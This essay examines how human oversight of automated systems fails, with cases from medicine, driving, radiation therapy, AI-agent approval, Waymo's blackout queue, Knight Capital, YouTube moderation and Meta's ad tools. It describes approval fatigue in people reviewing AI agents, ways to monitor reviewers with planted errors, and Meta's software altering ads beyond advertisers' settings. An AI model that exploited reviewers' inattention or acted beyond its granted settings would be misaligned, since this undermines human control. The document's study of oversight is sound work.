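The physicians had some reason to defer at first. When a physician who is right 80% of the time disagrees with an AI that is right 96% of the time, the AI is correct in about 86% of those disagreements. Deferring is sensible in each case, but it prevents the physician from learning that the 96% figure no longer holds. The physicians' ratings fit this explanation. Among those who classified first, confidence in their own initial answers had fallen by the third block, but their trust in the AI did not clearly fall until the fourth. Schlicker and colleagues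 tentatively suggest that the advertised accuracy led physicians to doubt themselves before they doubted the AI.

The trial covered one laboratory task, with no patient to examine and no other clinical information. Eighteen of the participants were final-year medical students and only 11 were experienced doctors, although experience made no difference to the results. The AI also deteriorated within 40 recordings until it was wrong every time, which few real faults would cause. A subtler fault would probably be harder to notice, but a real doctor might learn of it from a patient's later tests. The last block combined wrong advice with mismatched sounds and pictures, so the researchers cannot tell which affected its results more.

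### Looking at the danger

Drivers can make a similar mistake while looking at an obstacle. In *Automation Expectation Mismatch*, Victor, Tivesten and colleagues (2018) tested drivers for Volvo Cars on a track in Sweden. In two of the experiments, 76 people spent 30 minutes supervising a car that appeared to drive itself behind another vehicle. The vehicle in front then swerved out of the lane, revealing a rubbish bag or a stationary dummy car. The test car did not brake or give a warning, and 21 of the 76 drivers (28%) hit the object while looking at it.

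*Driver conflict response during supervised automation* (Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues, 2021) describes the test in more detail. The cars travelled at up to 70 km/h, and the drivers had about three seconds to react once the object came fully into view. The researchers had told them that they might need to intervene for objects in the lane. Drivers who looked away too long received reminders. Thirty of the drivers had to keep their hands on the wheel, but this made no difference to how they responded.

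Of the drivers who crashed, 95% said afterwards that they had expected the car to act. Only drivers who reported high trust in the automation crashed, but the researchers asked about trust after the incident, so some drivers may have reported high trust to explain their crash. An earlier analysis of the same drives found that 70% of the drivers who crashed had paid little visual attention to the road in the preceding half hour. Watching the road was therefore still useful, but drivers also had to understand that the car would not stop.

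The car had not malfunctioned, because an obstacle in the lane was a known limitation of the system. Software can likewise work as designed while conditions around it become abnormal. A stock planner might watch flour sales triple on a dashboard and do nothing, assuming the software will adjust.

### Warnings that operators learn to ignore

A system that constantly reports faults can fail in the same way as one that reports none. Leveson and Turner (1993), in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*, examined a computerised radiation therapy machine that gave patients massive overdoses in six known accidents between June 1985 and January 1987, causing deaths and serious injuries.

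When the Therac-25's software detected what it classed as a minor problem, it paused the treatment, kept the settings and displayed a code such as "Malfunction 54". The operator could resume by pressing the P key. These pauses could happen up to 40 times a day. The patient had typically received less than the full dose, so resuming was usually the right response.

According to a US Food and Drug Administration memorandum quoted in Leveson and Turner's account, the operator's manual for the Therac-25 radiation therapy machine did not mention the malfunction codes, and the maintenance manual listed them without explanation. Neither manual suggested that the codes could indicate danger to a patient. An operator involved in one of the overdoses testified that she had become insensitive to malfunctions, since most had nothing to do with patient safety.

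Closer attention by the Therac-25's operator might not have saved the patients, because the program did not indicate when radiation had exceeded what the machine's sensors could measure. She therefore could not tell a harmless pause from a lethal one. Leveson and Turner attribute the accidents mainly to software errors and the manufacturer's poor engineering practice. The machine's messages lost their meaning over months of ordinary use, whereas in an industrial alarm flood, hundreds of other alarms can obscure a real warning within minutes.

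### Approving the work of AI agents

Many AI agents repeatedly stop to ask for permission, which can recreate the Therac-25's problem in an office. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that this kind of supervision weakens the abilities it depends on. Someone who approves one request after another stops reading them closely, which is known as approval fatigue. The agent also does the work that would have kept the person's skills up to date.

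The volume of material makes this worse. To judge a single request, a supervisor may need to know the agent's plan, the tools it has used and what it has already changed, and the agent generates this information faster than anyone can read it. People therefore take shortcuts. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced programmers treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its automated tests. These shortcuts save time in normal work but fail when the agent departs from its plan or the tests do not cover the new situation.

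Careless approvals may also affect later versions of a system. Developers can use people's responses as training data, so an approval given without reading may teach the next version that bad work is acceptable. Mitchell and colleagues base their position on earlier studies and users' own accounts, and did not run an experiment with agents. Their case for approval fatigue is plausible, but they do not measure how fast it sets in or how many harmful actions people approve because of it.

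In early March 2026, Amazon's shopping site and app failed for nearly six hours. The Financial Times reported in *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages* that Dave Treadwell, the senior vice-president responsible for the site, had called staff to a meeting about recent incidents. According to the newspaper, his briefing note said that junior and mid-level engineers would need a more senior engineer to sign off any change made with AI assistance. Ars Technica's *After outages, Amazon to make senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes* (2026) reported that the note also listed new uses of generative AI without fully established safeguards among the causes of the incidents.

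Amazon disputes this account. It told Fortune that junior and mid-level engineers do not need such approval (Rogelberg, 2026, *‘Proceed with caution’*). In its own statement, Amazon calls reports of new approval requirements false and says that only one of the incidents involved AI tools and none involved code written by AI. The Financial Times saw two versions of the meeting document, and the later one omitted the earlier one's reference to AI-assisted changes (Fortune, 2026). The evidence for the sign-off rule is therefore a newspaper's account of an internal note.

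According to Amazon, the one AI-related incident involved an engineer following inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. A senior engineer who knew the wiki was out of date could have caught the mistake, but one who only read the proposed change and found it reasonable would probably have approved it. Amazon also said that its systems had let the error spread further than it should have. Limiting how much of the site one change can affect would reduce that damage even if nobody noticed the mistake.

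Three months later, Amazon security executive Eric Brandwine, a vice-president and distinguished engineer, told The Register that a human in the loop "isn't necessarily the gold standard", according to The Next Web's *Amazon says human-in-the-loop AI oversight is failing because humans stop paying attention*. He expects people who repeatedly approve AI agents' actions to do a good job at first, then an acceptable one and soon a poor one. He compared them to hospital staff who stop responding to machines that beep without reason.

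Brandwine gave no measurements, and he was one executive, not a group of engineers reporting on the sign-off rule. Hembree (2026) points out in *Why Amazon Says Human-in-the-Loop AI Oversight Is Failing* that Amazon also sells services for running AI agents, and that customers can run far more of them if no person has to approve each step. Still, Brandwine's prediction agrees with what Parasuraman and Manzey found in other fields.

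### Which remedies work?

Some obvious remedies have failed when tested. The Volvo drivers crashed despite instructions, reminders and having their hands on the wheel, and classifying each recording first did not improve the physicians' performance. In *The ironies of 'human factors'*, Hollnagel and Dekker (2024) extend Bainbridge's idea to the standard remedies of training, procedures, better design and more automation. Each can add to the problem it is meant to solve, as when a mandatory checklist gives an inattentive operator another item to tick.

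Bainbridge suggested that operators practice by controlling the process by hand for a short time in every shift, or by using a simulator if that was impractical. A simulator cannot reproduce a fault that nobody has thought of, so she advised teaching general problem-solving strategies instead of fixed responses. Airlines encourage pilots to fly by hand occasionally to maintain their skills, according to The Straits Times' *Why it’s hard for humans to have the final say over AI*.

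Some evidence suggests that skills do need protecting. Budzyń and colleagues' 2025 study of colonoscopy, which Schlicker and colleagues cite, looked at procedures that doctors performed without AI. Doctors found at least one precancerous growth in about 28% of these procedures before their clinics introduced AI, and in 22% afterwards. The study was observational, so other changes at the clinics may have contributed.

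Practice prepares people to take over from automation, but it may not help them notice when they should. The physicians in the heart-sound trial accepted bad advice even though their unaided accuracy held up. Their first answers would have been more useful to a hospital, which could have used software to count how often all the physicians disagreed with the AI. Under the assumptions in the table, 24 physicians classifying ten recordings each would disagree with it about 62 times in the first block and 106 times in the second. Chance alone would rarely move the first figure by more than 14, so the software could have raised an alarm while the AI was still right 60% of the time.

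A retailer could do the same by having planners forecast 20 products by hand each week before they see the software's figures. This would give them practice and produce a running count of their disagreements with the software. The count would miss errors that the planner and the software share, such as when both forecast a normal spring and the spring turns out to be abnormal.

Another remedy is to plant errors. Suppose a reviewer handles 100 requests a day and one in 1,000 is harmful, so a real error appears about once every ten days. If the firm plants two fake errors a day and blocks them from taking effect, the reviewer has a reason to keep looking. The firm can also estimate the reviewer's detection rate. If the reviewer catches 14 of the 20 errors planted over ten days, the estimate is 70%, but with so small a sample the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 46% to 88%.

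The evidence that planted errors help reviewers notice real ones is indirect. In the life-support experiments, people who had never seen the aid fail were more likely to follow it without checking, and Manzey and colleagues found that a failure changes people's behaviour more than a run of good performance does. Seeing a system fail in training seems to work better than being told that it can. But Bainbridge warned that artificially raising a computer's failure rate would make operators distrust it. She cited a study in which people with a computer aid performed worse because they made every decision themselves and then had to check the computer. A firm can reduce this risk by telling reviewers that it plants errors and by revealing each one soon afterwards. Planted errors also resemble faults that somebody has already imagined, so catching them is weak evidence that a reviewer would recognise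 a new kind of failure.

Operators need independent information to catch most errors. The Therac-25's operators had none about the true dose, and being careful could not make up for that. But the physicians could replay each heart sound and the drivers could see the obstacle, so having the information is not always enough. It also has to make clear to operators that they need to act. A message that the car has not detected the object ahead would give a driver more information than an instruction to keep looking at the road. Bainbridge similarly wrote that automatic systems "should fail obviously".

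It may also help if a system supplies information without a recommendation. Manzey and colleagues describe a study of pilots dealing with ice on their aircraft. One aid told them where the ice had formed, and another also told them what to do about it. Both aids improved the pilots' decisions when the aids were right and worsened them when the aids were wrong, but the one that gave recommendations did more harm. An experiment by Lorenz and colleagues points the other way. People checked diagnoses more carefully when the system would act by itself unless they vetoed it. That arrangement also gave them a fixed time to check, which may explain the difference.

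Finally, a firm can have its reviewers check only the riskiest requests. Suppose an agent makes 400 requests a day, four of them harmful, and a reviewer has four hours to check them, or 36 seconds each. If the reviewer catches 30% of harmful requests at that speed, they stop an average of 1.2 of the four. Now suppose a filter automatically approves the 360 least dangerous requests and sends the other 40 to the reviewer, who has six minutes for each and catches 80% of the harmful ones. If three of the four harmful requests are among the 40, the reviewer stops an average of 2.4, twice as many as before. The filter improves on the original arrangement if it sends the reviewer more than 1.5 of the four harmful requests on average.

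These detection rates are invented, and a firm would have to plant errors to measure its own. The reasoning is consistent with the finding that people grow more complacent when tasks compete for their attention. Harmful requests also now make up 7.5% of what the reviewer sees, up from 1%, so careful review catches one more often. Mitchell and colleagues similarly recommend making users pause at a few important points and rotating reviewers before they tire.

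A filter that judges risk from past cases may let a risky request through without anyone seeing it, such as a routine order for party supplies the day before a lockdown. It is safer to sort requests by how much money they commit and whether anyone can undo them, because neither depends on the present resembling the past.

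## What happens when many systems need human help at once?

Firms usually plan their support staffing as though each system needs help independently of the others. These plans fail under abnormal conditions because one cause affects many systems at once.

Suppose a company runs 3,000 driverless taxis, and each requests help from a remote worker about once an hour. An average of 50 requests then arrive each minute, and each takes one worker a minute to answer. If the requests are unrelated, more than 70 arrive in only about one minute in 300, so a team of 70 workers would rarely fall behind and would soon catch up. But if a power cut knocks out hundreds of traffic lights, hundreds of cars have the same reason to request help at the same time, and the company can't tell much from a year of ordinary records about how high the peak will be.

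### How the queue builds

Suppose the power cut raises requests to 100 a minute for half an hour, while the 70 workers still answer 70 a minute. The queue grows by 30 a minute, so 900 requests are waiting at the end, and the last of them waits about 13 minutes. Once requests fall back to 50 a minute, the backlog shrinks by only 20 a minute, so clearing it takes another 45 minutes.

| Situation | Requests per minute | Answers per minute | Waiting after 30 minutes | Longest wait |
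|---|---|---|---|---|
| The surge above | 100 | 70 | 900 | 13 minutes |
| Ten extra workers | 100 | 80 | 600 | 8 minutes |
| Each answer takes 75 seconds | 100 | 56 | 1,320 | 24 minutes |
| A larger surge | 150 | 70 | 2,400 | 34 minutes |

Unfamiliar questions take longer to answer, and the third row shows that fifteen extra seconds per request nearly double the longest wait. This example is simpler than a real queue. A waiting car cannot make another request, which slows the queue's growth, but it can block the cars behind it, which may then need help too.

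### San Francisco, 20 December 2025

Waymo runs driverless taxis in several American cities. On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electricity substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. In a filing to the state regulator, Waymo (2026) reported that 829 of its cars drove in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. The cars were designed to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, and mostly did so. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day.

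In some cases, however, a car asked a remote worker to confirm that it was safe to go. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) says that in February 2026 about 70 of these workers were on duty worldwide at any time, serving a fleet of 3,000 across all its cities, or one worker for every 43 cars. The company stresses that they do not drive the cars and that the software may reject their advice. But a car that has asked for confirmation waits for the reply, so the worker is a gate, in Baum and Laux's sense, and a backlog can form.

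The backlog took hours to appear. Some signals failed around noon, but the cars had no notable trouble at first. Waymo started returning some cars at about 3 p.m., but only because its own facilities had lost power. At about 5 p.m., requests rose far above their usual level, replies slowed, and some cars stood still at junctions where the signals were out. Waymo suspended service at about 5:55 p.m. and hurried to park or recall its cars. Service resumed the next day, except where the power was still out.

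Some driverless cars remained on the streets after the suspension. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) identified 42 reported incidents involving driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. The largest number came between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo had stopped taking new passengers. Waymo had let riders finish their trips, and cars returning to a depot could still encounter dark traffic signals.

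### The second queue

City officials who wanted a car moved had to call Waymo's hotline for first responders and wait in another queue. Because of the power cut, emergency dispatchers were also receiving about 40% more calls than on an average day, and the fire department 58% more. Between roughly 3 and 8 p.m., dispatchers called Waymo 31 times and spent two hours and 36 minutes on those calls, mostly on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes.

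SFMTA's filing describes what happened in the meantime. A stalled Waymo blocked an ambulance dispatched at 5:14 p.m. Staff called the hotline at 5:28 and 5:55 to ask when a crew would come, and the ambulance arrived 40 minutes late. Another car blocked a fire engine heading to a burning building, and a dispatcher who had called at 5:43 was still on hold ten minutes later. Firefighters at the substation had to move a Waymo to make room for other crews. One public transport vehicle was delayed by 41 minutes.

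Mayor Daniel Lurie got through to Waymo by calling its co-chief executive, Tekedra Mawakana. He told reporters that he had asked for the cars to come off the road immediately, according to Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages*. A mayor's phone call is a poor substitute for a working hotline, and the hotline's weakness was known six months before the power cut. During an earlier emergency, on 8 June 2025, dispatchers made five calls to the hotline, lasting 38 minutes in all, but got no effective response until the mayor sent a text message.

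The city admits that it cannot use its records to separate the harm done by the cars from the harm done by the power cut, because its staff were busy with the emergency and did not log every stalled car. Waymo's share of the evening's gridlock is therefore unclear, although the ambulance delay is well documented.

### Were there 1,593 cars or 1,593 stops?

Accounts differ on the scale of the disruption that evening. The county transportation authority's summary of a City Hall hearing on 2 March 2026 reports "over 1500 Waymo robotaxis stalled" (SFCTA). That figure cannot be right, because Waymo had only about 1,000 cars in the city, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025).

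At the hearing, Supervisor Bilal Mahmood cited Waymo data showing 1,593 "stoppages", which The Voice of San Francisco compared with the company's statement that just over 800 cars had entered the area. The regulator defines a stoppage as lasting at least two minutes and involving a car that cannot proceed without outside help. The 829 cars therefore averaged almost two stoppages each. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reported that Waymo had at first withheld the number as a trade secret. The company released it three weeks later.

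People retrieved the car by hand in 63 of 1,593 stoppages. The other 1,530 make up 96.05%, which fits Waymo's statement that the car eventually drove on by itself in over 96% of stoppages. CBS News' *Waymo execs testify at San Francisco City Hall* describes the 63 as cars stopped in intersections, but according to Waymo's filing, some of them had parked out of the way of traffic.

The larger number doesn't measure the queue for remote help either, because it includes cars held up by ordinary congestion or other drivers and leaves out every wait shorter than two minutes. The length of the stops would be more informative, since a two-minute pause is a nuisance but a 40-minute one can hold up an ambulance. Waymo declined to tell the supervisors how long its disabled cars had obstructed traffic.

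### Fewer requests or more people?

Waymo responded mainly by making its cars request human confirmation less often. It had introduced the confirmation checks as a precaution when its fleet was small, and they had worked in smaller power cuts. As a manual correction to the whole fleet, Waymo can now mark a region as blacked out. Its director of product management, Chinmay Jain, told the hearing that cars in such a region "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance" at dark lights, according to Wang (2026), in *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*. Waymo also added an internal alert for a sudden rise in requests about dead signals, so that staff can act before a long queue forms.

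Billy Riggs, an engineering professor at the University of San Francisco, told CBS News that the cars could have pulled over without a mobile connection, but that regulators had required one because people do not trust robots in an emergency. He thinks less human involvement would make the cars safer. CBS News also reported that the cars lost contact when the mobile network failed, whereas Waymo blamed the volume of requests in its filing and did not mention a lost connection. Riggs's general point holds under either account, because a car that can safely decide for itself does not have to wait for human help.

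Missy Cummings directs a robotics centre at George Mason University and formerly advised the federal road safety regulator. She told Reuters, in a report carried by the Cyprus Mail, that remote staff exist for when the system does not respond as it should, and that the federal government should make sure companies have backup remote operations for a catastrophic failure. Philip Koopman of Carnegie Mellon University told Fortune (2025) that the outage was an "operational management failure" more than a software one. He thinks regulators should now demand proof that companies can handle an earthquake. Both experts would require extra permits for fleets above a certain size.

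In the earlier example, the company could prevent the queue either by hiring 30 more workers, an increase of 43%, or by changing the software to cut requests by 30%. The software change is better for a growing company because it still works if the fleet doubles, whereas the staff would have to double too. But it helps only with causes that somebody has foreseen, so programming a car to expect dark traffic lights won't help it on a flooded street.

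Fewer confirmations also mean fewer chances for a remote worker to catch a mistake. Police were directing traffic by hand at some junctions that evening, and a car that treated such a junction as an ordinary four-way stop could make a mistake. Waymo has published no figures on how often a worker's answer differed from what the car would have done. If workers nearly always told the car to go, the company lost little by requesting fewer confirmations.

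Backup staff can handle questions that nobody predicted if they start quickly. Waymo's requests for help first rose well above normal at about 5 p.m., and the company suspended service 55 minutes later, so reserves who needed an hour to log in would have missed the worst of the surge. Remote help also doesn't work for a car that has broken down. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor who helps define standards for automated driving, takes the jams as evidence that there should be a minimum standard for how a car behaves while it waits for help.

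### Gridlock and floods in 2026

The next large failure came without dark signals on 4 July 2026, when more than 100,000 people gathered on San Francisco's waterfront for fireworks. Dozens of Waymos created a traffic jam that lasted for hours in the Presidio, a large park (KALW's *New federal bill would create safety regulations for driverless cars* (2026)). Some cars reportedly ran out of battery. CBS News' *San Francisco cracks down on where robotaxis can go during Fleet Week* reports that tow trucks took hours to reach them because the trucks were stuck in the same traffic. ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026) quotes Lurie's complaint to the state that manual controls meant for public safety staff had reportedly not worked as designed. Waymo replied that it had successfully supported some of the city's biggest events.

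More remote workers would have done little to help a car stuck in traffic with a flat battery. Keeping the cars away might have helped, and the date of the fireworks was known in advance. In October the city did this for Fleet Week, an annual naval festival, by closing part of the northern waterfront to robotaxis, but not to ordinary taxis, from 10 a.m. to 6 p.m. on three days.

Waymo has also begun to suspend service earlier. On 18 November 2026 it paused service in San Francisco only after cars had become stuck on flooded streets, according to Engadget's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026). Five days later it stopped at 4 a.m., ahead of forecast storms, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo pauses service ahead of San Francisco storms* (2026). Cars kept in the depot don't need remote help or block ambulances. But this leaves passengers without a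 ride, and it doesn't work for events that can't be forecast, such as a substation fire. Smith told ABC7 that keeping driverless cars away from big events could work for a while but not permanently, since people such as hospital technicians still have to get to work.

### New rules and proposals

San Francisco cannot impose such standards alone, because the state regulates driverless cars. The San Francisco Board of Supervisors' *Meeting Minutes* (2026) record that the supervisors' committee heard the evidence in March and filed it. Mahmood pointed to a state law that would require companies to answer first responders within 30 seconds, compared with the 53 minutes in December. *San Mateo Congressman Introduces Federal Bill Regulating Robotaxis During Emergencies* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that new California rules for driverless cars took effect on 1 July, three days before the fireworks.

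After the Fourth of July, Lurie asked the state to require companies to clear disabled cars from traffic quickly, reroute during emergencies, share live data with local agencies and show that their systems can withstand a surge in demand before they expand (News Anyway's *San Francisco AV Regulations* (2026)). SFMTA had already asked for emergency plans that grow with the fleet, and for joint exercises to test them. These exercises could measure how long the last caller waits.

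A California bill, SB 1246, would require one remote worker for every five passenger cars, according to the California Assembly Transportation Committee's description of one version. An earlier version required one for every three. For 3,000 cars, these ratios would mean 600 or 1,000 workers instead of about 70. If each request takes a minute, one worker for five cars can keep up as long as each car needs help no more than once every five minutes. At Waymo's ratio in February, the limit would have been once every 43 minutes.

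Reason Foundation's *California Senate Bill 1246 would disrupt autonomous vehicle regulatory modernization* objects that a fixed ratio ignores how often the cars ask for help. The criticism is fair, because a company whose cars rarely asked would have to pay hundreds of people to wait, and people with little to do tend to lose attention. A different provision, summarised by CalMatters, would require enough communications capacity for the largest number of remote sessions at one time. That comes closer to addressing the problem, although the capacity only helps if someone is available to respond. The legislature passed the bill and sent it to the governor for signature, according to *Senator Cortese’s SB 1246 Heads to Governor, Demanding Accountability Over Autonomous Vehicles*, from Senator Dave Cortese's office.

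Federal action has been weaker so far. In a July 2026 letter, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration told developers that driverless cars endanger the public if they cannot safely deal with first responders. The letter set no performance standard and is not a binding rule, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026). In March, Senator Ed Markey had asked the agency to investigate remote assistance after finding that about half of Waymo's remote workers were in the Philippines (Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026)).

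At the end of July, Congressman Kevin Mullin introduced the *AV Emergency Response Coordination Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), which would set minimum standards for how AV companies work with emergency services. It would create a 24-hour hotline and let local officials ask companies to keep their cars out of an area. Waymo supports the bill, according to Maxwell. It would have to pass both chambers before it bound anyone. Even then, the hotline's usefulness would depend on its staffing, since San Francisco's dispatchers already had a number to call in December 2025.

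### When the people disappear

A crisis can also reduce staff while the work continues. In March 2020, the pandemic forced YouTube to send many of its content reviewers home. Software normally flagged videos that might break the rules, and people decided whether to remove many of them. With fewer reviewers, YouTube let the software remove more videos without human review, whereas Waymo's cars later stood still when nobody answered.

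The company had to choose between leaving up harmful videos and taking down harmless ones. It chose to risk removing too much, particularly where it suspected violent extremism or danger to children. Removals in those areas more than tripled. Its transparency reports give the totals.

| | January to March 2020 | April to June 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Videos removed | 6.1 million | 11.4 million |
| Appeals by uploaders | about 166,000 | about 325,000 |
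| Videos reinstated on appeal | about 41,000 | about 160,000 |
| Share of appeals that succeeded | 25% | about 50% |

YouTube had expected more mistakes and assigned extra staff to appeals. This was a sensible use of scarce reviewers, because they could focus on videos whose owners believed the software was wrong. The company also usually did not give uploaders a "strike", a penalty that can lead to losing a channel, when no person had reviewed the video. YouTube could restore a wrongly removed video, but if it was topical, its owner might already have lost the audience for it.

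The doubled success rate is good evidence that the software made more mistakes without people, but it does not show how many more. Uploaders appealed fewer than 3% of removals, and those who did probably had stronger cases than those who did not. The 160,000 reinstated videos were 1.4% of all removals, so at least that share was removed wrongly. If the other removals had been wrong as often as the appealed ones, the share would have been about half. The true share is somewhere between the two. More uploads during lockdown may also explain part of the rise in removals, and the first quarter already included two weeks of reduced review.

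In September 2020 YouTube's chief product officer, Neal Mohan, told the Financial Times that the company was bringing back more human reviewers because they could make finer judgements than the software.

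## What goes wrong when automation runs unattended?

Waymo's cars stopped when nobody responded to them, but most automated systems keep running. A fast system can do great damage before anyone understands the fault. Errors in a slower one can stay in public view for days because nobody is assigned to check it. The stockbroker Knight Capital lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes on 1 August 2012. In 2025 and 2026, software at Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, changed advertisers' pictures without their knowledge, and customers were sometimes the first to notice. No outside crisis caused either failure, so both are evidence of how automation fails under normal conditions.

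### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

Knight accounted for about 10% of trading in US-listed shares. Its SMARS order router split large orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) investigated the router's failure, and Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) traces the fault to Power Peg, a function that Knight stopped using in 2003 but left on its servers.

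Power Peg filled a large order by sending out small ones until a counter showed that the large order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and did not test Power Peg again. Power Peg would now keep sending orders indefinitely if it ran, but this did no harm while it was switched off.

In July 2012 Knight was preparing for the New York Stock Exchange's new programme for small investors' orders. Its engineers wrote code to replace Power Peg and reused Power Peg's flag, an on-off marker, to activate the new code. Any server that still had the old code would therefore start Power Peg when a flagged order arrived. A technician missed one of the eight servers when copying the new code, and Knight did not require a second person to check the work.

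On 1 August, the day the programme began, an internal system at Knight started emailing staff at 8:01 a.m. about an error labelled "Power Peg disabled". It sent 97 of these emails before the market opened at 9:30. Knight had not designed them as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. The SEC believes that either a second check of the servers or a procedure for handling the emails could have prevented the loss.

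After the market opened, seven servers worked correctly. The eighth received 212 customer orders and kept sending out small orders for each one, long after it had bought or sold the right number of shares. This produced 4 million trades in 154 stocks, an average of nearly 19,000 per customer order. Another part of Knight's system had recorded that the orders were complete, but that information never reached the router.

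By then, senior staff were watching a large position build up in an account that held trades the firm's systems could not match to an order. Their monitoring tool gave no alerts, did not display the account's limit and fell behind when trading was heavy. The account also mixed trades from several sources, so staff could not quickly trace them.

Knight had no procedure for such an incident and relied mainly on its technology team, who looked for the fault while the router stayed connected to the market. In one attempted repair, they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working, a natural response to a fault that appears just after a release. But the old code on those servers included Power Peg, and flagged orders were still arriving, so the seven servers began to fail in the same way as the eighth.

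When the orders stopped, Knight held about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares and had short positions of about $3.15 billion. Its eventual loss was roughly $10 million for each minute of the fault. Other investors also traded at distorted prices. In 37 of the stocks, the price moved by more than 10% while Knight's trades made up more than half the volume.

Staff could have disconnected the router without finding the cause. Suppose that disconnecting it for the morning would have cost $5 million in lost business, and that staff expected the fault to cost $45 million if it was real. The threshold for an override, c ÷ (L + c), would have been a 10% probability that the fault was real, and the positions on their screens surely justified a higher estimate. With the actual loss of $460 million, the threshold would have been about 1%.

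Knight had an earlier warning in October 2011, when a trading desk kept using test data after a weekend exercise and the firm lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that desk's system but didn't consider whether its other systems could also send bad orders. One of its trading groups had strategies that shut down automatically when their losses passed a limit, but the router had nothing similar.

### What Advantage+ decides

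Advantage+ is Meta's set of automated advertising tools. According to *Explaining Advantage+* (Rijo, 2026), an advertiser supplies a goal, a budget, a country and some pictures and text. The software then decides who sees which version of the ad, where it appears and at what price.

A Meta ad campaign counts as Advantage+ only if the software can move the budget around within the campaign, treat most of the advertiser's audience instructions as suggestions, and show the ad anywhere on Meta's services. Location and minimum age remain firm limits in practice. If the advertiser excludes even one placement, the campaign loses its Advantage+ status, which discourages small manual corrections. *Meta removes option to exclude ad placements* (Hutchinson, 2026) reported in August 2026 that brands would no longer be able to decide which of Meta's apps show their ads.

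Other Advantage+ features change the ad itself by cropping a picture, altering its background, rewriting the text or generating a new version. For ads from a shop's product catalogue, Meta's *Advantage+ Creative for Catalog* explains that the software picks a format each time it shows an ad and chooses which description to display, if any. Two people can therefore see different ads from the same campaign, and the advertiser has no single finished ad to approve.

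### Altered products and returning settings

*Meta is auto-generating AI ads for its advertisers* (Parisi, 2026) reports that customers of Snag, a British tights brand, complained about strange ads with an artificial sheen. Snag casts models of many sizes and says it never uses generative AI in its advertising. Its founder, Brie Read, showed Parisi altered versions of its ads that made models thinner, replaced Black models with white women and gave one woman three legs. Read said Meta was altering 5% of an advertiser's ads even after the company had opted out of every AI feature it could find.

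Accounts differ on how long this lasted. Parisi dates Snag's discovery to about January 2026, while Marketing Brew's *Meta’s AI push has made its way into ad creative* puts the first signs in the summer of 2025. Read told Parisi that Meta had switched the feature off for all advertisers. But Marketing Brew reports only that Meta switched off AI testing for Snag's account, and quotes a Meta spokesperson describing the tests as ongoing.

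In June 2026 the outdoor retailer REI ran an Instagram ad for a bicycle with a second set of handlebars sticking out of the saddle. The bicycle's maker had supplied a real photograph from a professional shoot. According to PPC Land's *REI's AI bike ad fiasco reveals a Meta auto-enrollment setting brands missed* (2026), REI said Meta had automatically enrolled the company in a tool that altered the picture. The ad ran for about a week, and REI removed it only after people mocked it on Reddit and Instagram.

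The Interline argues that probably nobody at REI or the bicycle maker saw the altered picture before the public did. That seems likely, because a person would hardly have approved it. In some other cases reported in the press, someone could review the change first. According to The Next Web's *Meta is pushing brands onto its AI ad tools*, the consultant Jessica Gleim has a client that sells a pyjama dress, which Meta's software proposed turning into a shirt and trousers. This was a recommendation, so Gleim could refuse it, which made her a gate in Baum and Laux's sense. REI was at most a switch, and it did not know there was anything to stop.

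Switching off Meta's AI ad features has not always worked. The agency Formada Social complained that the features came back on when it copied an approved ad, and that they then generated new pictures. Several agencies told Business Insider about a bug that turned settings back on. One executive said it had affected most of their 15 clients who advertised on Meta, according to EMARKETER's *Meta’s AI ad tools are creating new risks for marketers*. A Meta representative offered to check one agency's ads by hand before a big launch, which suggests the company took the problem seriously but had not yet solved it.

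A similar problem affected prices in November 2026. The marketing adviser Bram Van der Hallen found that Meta's software could take discounts from a shop's website and show them in a copied ad, even though the shop had turned promotions off in the original. Hutchinson (2026), in *Meta's AI ads included unapproved discounts*, reports that shops can prevent this, but through a setting in a different tool, Commerce Manager. The discounts were real offers on the shops' own sites, but a shop might unintentionally advertise to everyone an offer meant for returning customers.

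These cases show that the errors happen but not how often. Business Insider spoke to eight advertisers and agency executives, and people with complaints are more likely to talk to a reporter. Ashley Banks of the agency Iced Media told Parisi in February that she had seen no other AI-generated ads run without the advertiser's consent, although she confirmed that many features were on by default.

### Meta's replies and its evidence

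Meta maintains that advertisers are in control. It told Marketing Brew that its AI tests involve only a small share of the times an ad appears, and that advertisers can opt out in their account settings. A Meta spokesperson said in Marketing Brew's *How Meta’s AI push is changing ad creation* that since March 2026, the company has saved an advertiser's decision to opt out of its creative features and applied it to later campaigns. REI's ad and the reports of settings switching back on appeared after that date, though some of the agencies' experiences may be older.

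When Business Insider asked about the errors, Meta replied that its terms make advertisers responsible for reviewing what the AI produces. This is reasonable when a suggested picture waits for approval, but much less so when the software makes a new version after the advertiser has uploaded the ad. Meta's *Get Started with Advantage+ Creative* describes how to preview individual features, but an advertiser must first know that a feature is on. *Meta makes advertisers solely responsible for its AI ad edits* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the agency Exverus pulled running ads to remove Meta's changes, and that new terms from 30 October 2026 put any blame for such changes on the advertiser.

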